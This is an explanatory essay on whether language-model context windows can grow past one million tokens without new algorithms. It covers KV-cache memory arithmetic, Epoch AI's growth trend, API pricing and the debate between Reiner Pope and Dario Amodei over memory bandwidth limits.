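# Whether context windows beyond one million tokens need algorithmic breakthroughs

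## What a context window costs and what would count as an algorithmic unlock

A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one request, including its own output. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, and averages about three quarters of an English word. One million tokens is therefore around 750,000 words, or ten copies of the first Harry Potter novel according to the research group Epoch AI. The longest windows grew from a few thousand tokens in 2020 to a million or more in 2024, and most leading models have stayed near one million since. Some people think going much further will require a separate algorithmic breakthrough, while others expect more hardware, longer training and steady engineering to be enough.

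Interest in longer windows comes mostly from tasks that take longer than an afternoon. Epoch AI estimates that one million tokens cover about half an hour of screenshots for an AI agent following a computer screen, and ten million cover about six hours. Text takes far fewer tokens. Epoch AI roughly estimates that everything an office worker reads and thinks in a day comes to 100,000 tokens, which would make three million in a month. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has estimated a hundred million for the month. The two monthly figures differ by a factor of about thirty, but both exceed today's usual window.

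### Attention and the KV cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer pairs an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, with a feed-forward network that works on each token alone. For attention, the layer turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens up to that point, which gives one score per token, and rescales the scores into weights that add up to one. The result is the average of the values under those weights. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, write the operation as

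Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of one key. Each layer runs many copies of this operation side by side, with different queries, and engineers call the copies heads.

Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel. In decode, they generate the output one token at a time, and generating each one requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These don't change as the text gets longer, so the server stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache is normally kept in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast and scarce memory attached to an AI chip. Nvidia's H100, the chip Meta used to train its Llama 3 models, has 80 GB of HBM, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

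### Computation grows with the square of the input

During prefill, the model compares every token with every earlier token, so ten times the input requires a hundred times the attention computation. During decode, it compares only the newest token's query with the context, so the computation for each step grows in proportion to the context's length, as *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests, describes.

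The quadratic scaling of attention is a popular explanation for why context windows stop where they do, but specialists disagree about the length at which it becomes a problem. Patel and Singh write that the quadratic term dominates latency at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip startup MatX, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that it becomes noticeable only "up in the millions of tokens or so".

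Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has a published design that can be used to check this. Processing one token through its 405 billion parameters takes about 810 billion arithmetic operations. Attention adds roughly 8.3 million operations for every token already in the context, so it matches that amount at about 98,000 tokens. Over a prefill of one million tokens, attention would take around five times as much arithmetic as the rest of the model. Patel and Singh are therefore right about this kind of model. Pope's description better fits models in which only a few layers attend to the full context and the rest attend to a short stretch of it, a design that Pope mentions in the same conversation.

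Even so, the quadratic growth in compute is the more tractable problem. Prefill can run in parallel, so a developer can spread it over more machines. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) reports that a 128,000-token prefill of Llama 3 405B took 5.85 seconds on eight server nodes, and that the time for long inputs halved each time the number of nodes doubled. A server can also keep the cache of a long document and run prefill only on the new text when a later request begins with the same text.

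Attention's memory use no longer grows with the square of the context length either. Patel and Singh still describe it as quadratic, because the table of scores has an entry for every pair of tokens. But FlashAttention works through the scores in blocks and never stores the full table, which makes memory use linear, as *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) notes. The remaining demand on memory is the cache.

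### Memory grows in proportion to the input

Every token leaves keys and values behind in every layer. The memory that one token occupies is

cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key plus one value, and the head dimension is the length of each. KV heads are the sets of keys and values that a layer stores. In ordinary multi-head attention, every head has its own set. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several heads share one, and in multi-query attention, all heads share one. *GQA* (2023), a Google Research paper, describes how developers can convert an existing model to shared keys and values without training it from scratch. They average the key and value matrices of the heads to be merged, then continue training for a small fraction of the original steps.

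For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's paper lists 126 layers, 128 attention heads, 8 KV heads and a model dimension of 16,384. Dividing 16,384 by 128 heads gives a head dimension of 128, the figure that Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, also list. At 2 bytes per number:

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token

Each token, about three quarters of a word, takes half a megabyte of cache, so one million tokens would take 516 GB. This example is hypothetical because the model's window ends at 128,000 tokens, where the cache takes about 66 GB. The table below changes only the model's number of KV heads.

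| Design | KV heads | Bytes per token | Cache for one million tokens | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | 128 | 8,257,536 | 8.26 TB | 104 |
| Grouped-query attention (the real model) | 8 | 516,096 | 516 GB | 7 |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 64,512 | 64.5 GB | 1 |

The company Magic, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, said that Llama 3.1 405B would need 638 H100s per user to store a cache of 100 million tokens, close to the formula's 645. Older designs needed much more memory per token. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, used multi-head attention, and by Patel and Singh's calculation its cache would reach 618 GB at 128,000 tokens, more than the much larger Llama model would need for a million.

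The chips must store the cache and, during decode, read all of it again for each output token. For a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens, the total amount read grows as TS + T², according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026). When the chips serve many users at once, they can read the model's parameters once per step for all of them, but they must still read each user's cache separately because each one is different.

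But every factor in the formula is a design choice. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, explains many recent changes to them as attempts to shrink the cache. Developers can store numbers in fewer bits or share keys between heads. In multi-head latent attention, they store one small learned vector per layer instead of the keys and values.

### Advertised, served and usable length

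People use "context window" for three different lengths. The advertised length is what a developer states, the served length is what the developer can offer at a normal price, and the usable length is the longest input on which the model stays accurate.

Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that took ten million tokens but held it back because of the cost, so a company may be able to build a much longer context window than it serves. Companies also price long contexts differently. Willison noted that in March 2026 Anthropic began to charge its standard rate across the full million tokens of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while Google charged more above 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI charged more above 272,000 for GPT-5.4.

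Usable length can be lower still. Epoch AI estimated the input length at which models score 80 percent on two tests, one of story comprehension and one of finding a particular passage in a long conversation. The estimate was 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which Meta advertised at ten million tokens in 2025, and about 877,000 for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, advertised at one million. The Gemini estimate is somewhat doubtful. The story test stops at 192,000 tokens, so much of the estimate is extrapolated. Usable length also depends on the task as well as the model, and on a harder setting of the passage-finding test, with seven distracting passages instead of one, Gemini scored above 80 percent only at 8,000 tokens.

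An argument about one of these lengths may therefore fail for another. HBM arithmetic helps determine what length a company can serve, but it has little to do with the length the company advertises, and it cannot show whether a model finds the right passage among a million tokens. Better accuracy, in turn, does not reduce the memory required. Anyone who claims that windows cannot pass one million tokens without a breakthrough has to specify which length they mean, because Llama 4 Scout is already a counterexample for advertised length but not for usable length.

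### Three tests for an unlock

An algorithmic unlock is a single change of method that makes longer windows practical by cutting the memory or compute they need several-fold, a reduction that hardware trends would not have matched in the same period. Storing each cached number in one byte instead of two is useful, but it only halves the memory needed for the cache, which is not a several-fold reduction. A long run of small improvements doesn't count either, even if they multiply to a large reduction, because no single change produced it.

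High-bandwidth memory (HBM) per chip grew from 80 GB on Nvidia's H100 to about 288 GB on its Rubin generation, a factor of 3.6 in roughly four years. By comparison, grouped-query attention cut the cache of Llama 3.1 405B to one-sixteenth of what multi-head attention would need. That plausibly made the model's window practical, because one user's cache at 128,000 tokens fits on a single H100, while the multi-head version would take fourteen.

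So GQA looks like an unlock, but whether it counts as one depends on the baseline. Multi-query attention is older and saves more memory, but it lowers quality somewhat. Compared with it, GQA made the cache bigger and recovered accuracy. The fair comparison is with the best design that developers were willing to deploy at the time, and people can reasonably disagree about which one that was.

An algorithmic unlock must make longer windows practical, because a provider can use even a large efficiency gain for other things and leave window length unchanged. For example, if the cache shrinks to a quarter of its size, the same chips can hold four times as many users at the old window length.

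### Three claims that can come apart

Those who doubt that context windows will keep growing tend to argue that past growth came in jumps between plateaus, that growth past one million tokens requires new methods, and that forecasters should therefore not extrapolate from past growth.

The claim about jumps is historical, and frequent small steps in window length or in the cost of context would count against it. Pope describes windows that grew quickly from about 8,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 200,000 and then levelled off. Latent Space's *Context Drought*, a newsletter issue of March 2026, puts the plateau at one million. The figures probably differ because Pope means the length at which costs balance, while the newsletter means the window on offer. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress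 it packs into one step. If the longest windows grew about thirtyfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, an eightfold jump is worth only seven months. That comparison is a bit unfair to the claim, because any jumps in the record also made the fitted trend steeper.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, is the best-known advocate of the view that new methods are necessary. In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, he argued that models will not be able to attend to the whole internet by "purely scaling the existing solutions, which are quadratic". But Dean was talking about a billion or a trillion tokens. At a billion, a model like Llama 3.1 405B would need 516 TB of cache and a million times the attention computation of a one-million-token prefill, so his argument looks very strong. At ten million, it would need 5.2 TB of cache, the memory of 18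 Rubin chips for one user, which is expensive but possible. *Context Drought* doesn't show that new methods are necessary either, because its explanation is a shortage of HBM, which can end without them.

A provider serving several million tokens at a normal price, with accurate answers, would be evidence against the necessity claim if its attention design already existed when someone made the claim. Latent attention, for example, was a new method in 2024, but adopting it now is ordinary engineering. A longer window that relied on a newly invented design would be evidence for the claim.

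The advice against extrapolating does not follow from the other two claims. If unlocks arrive every couple of years, a trend line through the jumps will miss their dates but still be about right over the long run. Extrapolation could also fail when neither of the other claims holds, perhaps because memory stays expensive or customers stop paying for length. We can test the advice by checking whether a trend line fixed in advance predicts later window sizes better than a guess of no change. Epoch AI has argued that even a fraction of the past pace would soon have large consequences, while Latent Space offered to bet that windows would not go meaningfully above one million tokens before March 2028.

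## The record of window lengths and what extrapolation predicted

OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 2,000 tokens in 2020. Five years later Meta advertised ten million for Llama 4 Scout, 5,000 times as many. The large developers did not follow, and their flagship models of late 2026 take about one million tokens.

| Release | Model | Window in tokens | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | about 2,000 | yes |
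| June 2023 | GPT-4, long version | 32,000 | yes |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 | yes |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | yes |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,000,000 | yes |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | yes |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 | no |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | no |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | no |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | no |
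| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | no |

Epoch AI compiled most of the figures for 2023 to mid-2025, and "record" here means the longest window in its dataset. Among the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and the cheaper Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all have windows of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. TrustList's software directory page *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists OpenAI's flagship at 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for the input and 128,000 for the answer. OpenAI's documentation for the previous version, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same limits. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and the website AI Toolbox lists it at 1,048,576 tokens. Gemini 4 Argon also has a window of one million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*.

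Models with downloadable weights vary more. Alibaba published two Qwen2.5 models with one-million-token windows in January 2025, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick matched that length in April. But Tencent's Hy3, a much newer open model, has a window of 256,000 tokens, according to the newsletter Smol AI.

Several developers have also shortened their context windows. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a window of one million tokens, but eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* gives 400,000 for GPT-5.2. Google offered two million with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and again with an experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro in February 2025, but only one million with Gemini 2.5 Pro a month later. Google had advertised a two-million version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as "coming soon", but it never reached general release, according to FutureSearch's *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5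 Pro officially advertise* (2026). In June 2026 FutureSearch still put the chance of two million for Gemini 3.5 Pro at 46 percent, against 50 percent for one million.

Google presumably did not forget how to build a two-million-token window, so the length on offer is partly a product decision.

### Epoch AI's trend line

Epoch AI based its estimate of 30x growth a year on 123 models released between May 2023 and June 2025. It kept only the models whose windows were among the ten longest on the day of their release, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against release date. The slope of that line gives the 30x estimate, and release date accounts for about three quarters of the variation (R² = 0.76). To measure the uncertainty in the slope, Epoch AI resampled the data at random a thousand times, which gave a 90 percent interval of 10x to 50x.

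Because of the top-ten rule, the line tracks a leading group of models, whose windows can grow quickly while the record stays the same. Suppose one company offers a window of one million tokens and two others offer 32,000. If all three offer one million a year later, the record is unchanged, but the average on a logarithmic scale has risen from about 100,000 to one million, so the fitted line shows tenfold growth.

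In Epoch AI's data, a window of 32,000 tokens was enough to enter the top ten in late February 2024, and the record was Claude 2.1's 200,000. A year later, the tenth-longest window was one million tokens and the record was two million. The length needed to enter the top ten had grown about 31-fold, while the record had grown tenfold.

Refitting the published table shows that most of the growth was over once Gemini 1.5 was out, a year before the data end. A regression on the 38 models that pass the top-ten rule gives growth of about 26x a year, close to Epoch AI's rounded figure, with the same R² of 0.76. Only 13 of those models came out on or after 23 May 2024, the date Epoch AI gives for the first Gemini 1.5 model. Their growth rate is about 3.4x a year, or about 1.3x without Llama 4 Scout, though 13 models are too few for a precise rate.

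Growth also looks slower over a longer period. From GPT-3 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the record rose about a thousandfold in four years, or five- to sixfold a year. Comparing Claude 2 in July 2023 with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 gives a doubling each year.

### What the trend predicted

The simplest test starts from Gemini 1.5 Pro's two-million-token window in May 2024 and applies both Epoch AI's central growth rate and the lower end of its interval.

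| Date | At 30x a year | At 10x a year | Llama 4 Scout | Typical flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 60 million | 20 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| May 2026 | 1.8 billion | 200 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| November 2026 | 9.9 billion | 630 million | 10 million | 1 million |

By May 2026 the central projection was 180 times Llama 4 Scout's advertised window of ten million tokens and 1,800 times the window of a typical flagship. Even the slow projection was 20 times Scout's advertised window, and a product with a window of a hundred million tokens would have reached only half the slow projection. Scout's accuracy also falls off long before ten million tokens.

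This test is somewhat unfair to Epoch AI. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a far longer context window than other models when it came out, and the fitted line is at only about 210,000 tokens on that date. The data used to fit the line also covers the first year of the projection, so that year isn't really a forecast.

A fairer test is to extend the trend line past the end of the data. The line is at about six million tokens in June 2025, so growth of 10x a year would have given a model in the leading group about 60 million by June 2026. The flagships had one million, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 60. A forecast of no change, made in June 2025 from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have been within about 5 percent of the window lengths of Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's flagships in November 2026.

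Epoch AI didn't promise that 30x growth would continue. The interval of 10x to 50x describes only uncertainty about past growth. For the future, Epoch AI allowed for much slower growth and named two bottlenecks, the cost of long inputs and the slower research that comes with longer runs. It still thought that large consequences could come "very soon", but in November 2026 the leading developers' flagship models accepted at most about one million tokens.

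Extrapolation has also underestimated growth. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and the long version of GPT-4 in June 2023, the record window length rose 16-fold, or about 2.5x a year. Extending that trend to May 2024 gives about 80,000 tokens, but Google released a two-million-token window that month. A forecast of no change would have been even further off, at 32,000 tokens.

Extrapolating the trend predicted window lengths better than assuming no change in one period, and much worse in the next. The growth rate went from 2.5x a year to around 60x and then to almost nothing among the large developers. This record is decent support for the advice against extrapolating window lengths a year or two ahead, but it doesn't show whether a missing algorithm stopped the growth.

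### The plateau and two explanations of it

In *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, an interview from early 2026, Dwarkesh Patel described the same flattening to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Patel said windows had grown from 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, and had been in the "same-ish ballpark" for about two years since. That description is loose, because OpenAI's window grew eightfold between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1. Patel also said people report worse results with much longer inputs, and asked why Amodei still expected windows of ten or a hundred million tokens to work.

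Amodei replied, "This isn't a research problem. This is an engineering and inference problem." A developer has to train the model on long inputs and then learn to serve them, which means holding the whole KV cache in the chips' memory. Amodei suggested that the poor results come from training at a short length and serving at a longer one. On this account, longer contexts need no new idea, and Anthropic was working on both training and serving.

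If Amodei is right, context windows beyond one million tokens don't need algorithmic breakthroughs. But Amodei was speaking as the head of a company that sells long contexts, and admitted to no longer following the details of how engineers arrange the memory. Nine months later, Anthropic's longest listed window was still one million tokens. That does not refute Amodei, who gave no date for longer windows, and an engineering problem can take years to solve when the remedy is more memory.

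Latent Space was more pessimistic in *Context Drought*, written on the day Anthropic made its million-token window generally available. It estimated that windows had grown just under tenfold in two years, much more slowly than models had improved in cost, speed or quality. That is roughly 3x a year, a tenth of Epoch AI's rate. According to the newsletter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a town hall that windows would get 100 times longer, which would take a million-token window to 100 million tokens. The newsletter said it would bet on less. It gives no date for Altman's forecast, so nobody can check it yet.

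*Context Drought* attributes this to a worldwide shortage of memory chips. The newsletter quotes a podcast in which its editor, swyx, says windows will stay near one million tokens for five or even ten years. The guest, Doug O'Laughlin, mostly agrees but thinks more supply will probably appear eventually. The two then imagine "context rationing", in which free users get perhaps a thousand tokens and a million-token window becomes a luxury at a hundred times the price.

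Latent Space offered a bet that context windows would not go meaningfully beyond one million tokens before March 2028, and as of late 2026 it had not been proved wrong. The terms are open to dispute, because Llama 4 Scout's window was already longer than one million tokens when the newsletter offered the bet, and it is unclear whether a rise to two million would count as "meaningfully" beyond. The forecast of rationing by price has been less accurate.

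### The million-token window became common and cheaper

While the maximum length stayed the same, more developers reached it. In Epoch AI's table, only Google and Alibaba had models with windows of one million tokens or more at the end of 2024. Meta and OpenAI joined them in April 2025, and Anthropic followed in August. AI Central's *The million token models* says the race ended in early 2026, with five frontier models reaching one million tokens in a single quarter. That date is too late for at least one of the five, Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025.

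Anthropic had models that could process a million tokens two years before it sold a window of that length at its normal price. Willison, in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, quotes Anthropic's March 2024 announcement of Claude 3, which said that the models could accept more than a million tokens but would launch with 200,000. Seventeen months later, Anthropic opened a public beta of a million-token window for Claude Sonnet 4, but only to customers who had bought at least $400 of credit or had negotiated their own limits. It charged double for input above 200,000 tokens. After another seven months, it made the window generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and dropped the surcharge. Anthropic may have changed its attention design in those two years, so the delay can't show that engineering alone was enough.

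The table shows how several developers have priced long inputs. All prices are per million input tokens.

| Model | Date of price | Surcharge begins at | Price below | Price above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 128,000 | $3.50 | $7.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 200,000 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 200,000 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | none | $5.00 | $5.00 |
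| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 272,000 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | none | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 272,000 | $8.00 | $16.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | November 2026 | 100,000 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

OpenAI still applies the surcharge, which covers the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. An input of 272,000 tokens to GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $2.18, and one with a thousand more tokens costs about $4.37. The largest input the model accepts costs $14.75, about twice as much as the same number of tokens would cost with Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic has also brought back a surcharge for its cheapest model, Haiku 5.5. It costs five times as much above 100,000 tokens, according to ClaudeFast's *Every Claude Model*, a guide for Claude users.

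AI Central reads a flat price as a sign that the provider expects customers to fill the window and trusts its model to work well when they do. That's plausible, but a flat price doesn't show that long inputs have become as cheap to serve as short ones. Anthropic may be spreading the cost of long inputs across all its customers.

The fall in the price of a long request is easier to interpret. An input of 900,000 tokens cost $5.40 with Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. Fifteen months later, in November 2026, it cost a third as much with Sonnet 5.5 ($1.80) and at most 45 cents with Haiku 5.5. Thinner margins may explain some of the drop, but customers still paid less during a memory shortage that was expected to make long requests expensive. Anthropic apparently used part of its savings to lower prices and didn't use any to lengthen the window.

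The context windows offered to users also grew among models below the market maximum, which a chart of only the longest window would not show. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in the company's chat plans and one million for its successor, Fable 5.1. Models that the page doesn't name get 200,000.

Chat subscriptions do ration context in another way, by limiting total use. One reader of AI Central complained that large contexts use up the allowance on Claude's $20 plan after four or five questions.

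### Whether customers still need longer windows

Windows may also have stopped growing because developers found other ways to work with more text than fits in one. In compaction, the software summarises the older part of a conversation when the window fills, and the model continues from the summary. With retrieval, the text stays outside the window, and a search step brings in only the passages that seem relevant. An agent can hand parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own window, and read only their reports.

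These methods can cover far more text than any commercially available context window. Steven Johnson, who helped build Google's research assistant NotebookLM, said in November 2024 that the product could put 1.5 million words into the context window and "effectively fit 25 million words" with other tricks. Twenty-five million words is about 33 million tokens, more than three times Llama 4 Scout's window. In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* described a lead agent that can coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, sometimes more than a thousand, over several days. A thousand agents with one-million-token windows would together hold a billion tokens. No single agent would attend to all of that text, but a task that splits into separate parts doesn't require it.

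Short notes can also replace some long histories. *Context Drought* mentions work at IBM in which agents extracted reusable tips from records of their earlier attempts. With these tips, the agents completed 73.2 percent of tasks on AppWorld, a test for agents, up from 69.6 percent, and met 64.3 percent of scenario goals, up from 50.0 percent.

Filling a long window also has drawbacks for customers. AI Central notes that a model can take more than two minutes to process a full million-token input before it begins to answer, which rules out most interactive uses. Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding tool aider, wrote in January 2025 that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens of code. Models have improved a lot since then, but programmers probably learned from such experience to keep their inputs short.

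The timing only partly fits this explanation. Google's two-million-token window dates from May 2024. More than a year later, a Hacker News user described summarising old sessions by hand and pasting the summaries into new ones, because quality fell as the context grew. By the launch of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic supported compaction, a memory tool and automatic clearing of old tool results, according to the website claudekit. Automatic compaction therefore probably came too late to start the plateau, though it may help to sustain it, while retrieval was available early enough that it could have helped to start the plateau as well as sustain it.

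People summarise old context because the window is full, or because a full window is slow, expensive and less accurate, so the popularity of these workarounds could be a sign of unmet demand for longer windows. Epoch AI points out that a text summary would probably lose tacit knowledge, such as how an experienced worker does a task, and argues that much longer windows could let a model keep learning on the job. Summarising is a poor substitute for this kind of learning, since nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

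Google sold a two-million-token window with Gemini 1.5 Pro but went back to one million for its next flagship, which is the best evidence that few customers wanted more than one million. But at the May 2024 rate, filling the longer window cost $14 per uncached request for the input alone. Customers who declined to pay that may still have wanted the length at a lower price. Weak demand is therefore hard to separate from scarce memory as an explanation, because expensive memory is itself a reason to summarise text instead of filling a longer window.

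## How memory capacity and bandwidth limit the window that can be served

Chips that serve long contexts need enough HBM to hold every active user's KV cache and enough bandwidth to reread it for each new token. Reiner Pope derived both limits from a few equations in Patel's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture from April 2026.

### The time for one decode step

A server decodes for many users at once, producing one new token per step for every request in the batch. In each step, the chips read the model's weights and the users' caches from memory, and they multiply each new token by the model's active parameters, which are the ones used for that token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so most parameters are not used for that token. DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, has about 700 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token.

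The two kinds of work take at least this long:

compute time = B × N / C

memory time = (W + B × L × k) / M

B is the number of requests in the batch, N the number of active parameters, and C the number of parameters the chips can multiply per second. W is the size of the weights in bytes, L the context length in tokens, k the cache bytes per token, and M the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. The chips can compute and read memory at the same time, so a step takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Pope leaves out the arithmetic for attention itself.

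A provider pays for chips by the hour, so its cost per output token follows from the step time divided by the number of requests:

time per output token ≥ the larger of N / C and W / (B × M) + L × k / M

The weights term has B in the denominator because users in a batch share each read of the weights, so with a thousand users, each accounts for a thousandth of it. Pope estimates that serving without batches can cost a thousand times as much. The cache term, L × k / M, doesn't contain B, so it stays the same for each user however many are served together.

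In a large batch the weights term almost vanishes, and the two remaining terms are equal at a context length of

L* = N × M / (C × k)

Arithmetic determines the cost of an output token until the context reaches L*, so lengthening the context up to that point adds little to the cost. Beyond L*, the cost grows in proportion to the context. If L* is 200,000 tokens, an output token costs five times as much at one million tokens of context as it does at 200,000, and fifty times as much at ten million.

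The bandwidth limit applies only to output. When a user asks one short question about a million-token document, most of the processing is prefill, because the model reads a million tokens and writes a few hundred. Bandwidth matters much more for an agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens with a long context in memory.

### Llama 3.1 405B on a current rack

Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, links 72 Rubin GPUs with a total of 20.7 TB of HBM, according to Wccftech. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB. A user with a million tokens needs 516 GB, so the remaining 19.9 TB has room for 38 such users, each occupying nearly two GPUs. The same rack could hold about 3,900 users with 10,000 tokens each, but only three with ten million.

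Bandwidth determines how fast those 38 users get their answers. Tom's Hardware reported 22 TB/s per Rubin GPU at the launch in January 2026. Nvidia has since lowered the figure to 19.2 TB/s, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). Schilling's *Für Vera Rubin* (2026) also reported a cut. At 19.2 TB/s, the rack needs 14.8 milliseconds to read the weights and all 38 caches, so each user gets at most 68 tokens per second.

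The arithmetic, including attention, would take only about 1.2 milliseconds of each step at the 16-bit speed NVIDIA lists, so more than 90 percent of the rack's computing power would go unused. Without attention's arithmetic, L* for this model on this rack is about 7,500 tokens, and a million tokens is more than 130 times that.

Pope uses $2 an hour as a round figure for renting a GPU. At that price, a million output tokens would cost about $16 with a million-token context and about $160 with a ten-million-token context. Real prices would be higher, because Rubin GPUs presumably rent for more than $2 and no server runs at its theoretical limit. But this rack could serve a million-token context as an expensive product, even with a 2024 model whose cache is large by today's standards.

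Spreading the model over more racks does not lower the cost per user. In pipelining, each rack holds some of the layers, and a request passes from one rack to the next. That divides the weights over more chips, but a rack would be idle whenever its only batch was elsewhere. To keep P racks busy, the provider needs P groups of requests in flight. If each rack has E chips and each group has b requests, the memory needed on one chip is

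W / (E × P) + b × L × k / E

The number of racks, P, drops out of the second term because, with more racks, each chip stores fewer layers of every cache but for proportionally more users. A bigger rack delivers tokens sooner, since more GPUs can read one user's cache in parallel, but the provider has to pay for those GPUs.

### Estimating a cache from an API price

Patel pointed out to Pope that Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 requests above 200,000 tokens. Pope guessed that this threshold lies close to L*, the length at which reading the cache begins to cost more than the arithmetic. Solving for k then gives the size of the cache:

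k = N × M / (C × L*) = 100 billion / (300 × 200,000) ≈ 1,667 bytes per token

This is about 310 times less than Llama 3.1 405B uses. Pope called it plausible, if perhaps a little small. A model could reach roughly this size if all its layers shared one set of keys and values, with eight KV heads of dimension 128. At one byte per number, it would store 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 bytes per token.

Some of the estimate's assumptions are weak. The figure of 100 billion active parameters is Pope's guess, and doubling it would double the result. The estimate also assumes a batch so large that reading the weights takes negligible time. If reading them takes longer, the cache must be smaller.

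The ratio of computing speed to bandwidth, C / M, is given as 300, which is in the wrong units for this estimate. Pope counts multiplications of 4-bit numbers and multiplies by half a byte, the size of each number. This is correct for finding the best batch size, but k depends on the number of multiplications per byte of bandwidth, which would be 600. With 4-bit arithmetic, the estimate therefore falls to 833 bytes. The original 1,667 is about right for a model that calculates with 8-bit numbers, which halves the speed.

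Pope also assumes that prices follow costs, since a rival could otherwise undercut the provider. This is doubtful because Anthropic dropped its own surcharge above 200,000 tokens in March 2026. With Pope's other numbers, a balance at one million tokens or more would imply a cache of at most 333 bytes per token. Anthropic may have cut its cache that much, but it more likely chose to average the cost over its customers.

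The formula measures bytes read, which equal bytes stored only if the model reads its whole cache at every step. With sparse attention, the model reads only part of the cache for each new token, so the number of bytes stored can be much larger than the number read. If a model read one cached token in ten, 1,667 bytes read per token of context would mean 16,670 bytes stored, and a million tokens would take up 16.7 GB instead of 1.7 GB.

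Even with those uncertainties, the estimate suggests that Google's model is far from the capacity limit. At 1,667 stored bytes per token, a 100-million-token context would take 167 GB and fit on one Rubin GPU. Reading it is the larger obstacle, because each output token would require reading 500 times as many stored bytes as at 200,000 tokens.

### Pope and Amodei on the memory wall

Patel asked Pope what it would take to reach a hundred million tokens. Pope answered that memory bandwidth makes this prohibitively expensive and added, "I actually don't see a very good path to solving that." Pope thinks HBM is not getting hugely better and takes the flat window lengths of the past year or two as a sign that providers have settled at the length where costs balance. Pope called sparse attention a big improvement but thought providers might already be using it. Making attention even sparser would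 hurt quality because the model would read too few tokens.

Amodei, who regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, had told Patel two months earlier that the only obstacle is inference, where the difficulty is storing and moving the cache.

They agree that memory is the bottleneck but disagree about whether existing methods can overcome it. Amodei named no method, so his claim is hard to test. Anthropic may have methods it hasn't published, and Pope said that it is hard to know what the leading developers use. Researchers have to find out by experiment how sparse attention can get before accuracy suffers, because they can't calculate it from equations about chips.

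Pope's argument from the plateau is the weaker part of the case. L* is the length beyond which longer contexts cost a provider extra. This may explain a surcharge, but the provider can still sell longer windows to anyone willing to pay. Google did this with Gemini 3.1, whose window was five times the length at which the surcharge began. Pope's plateau of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens was also well below the windows on sale by then.

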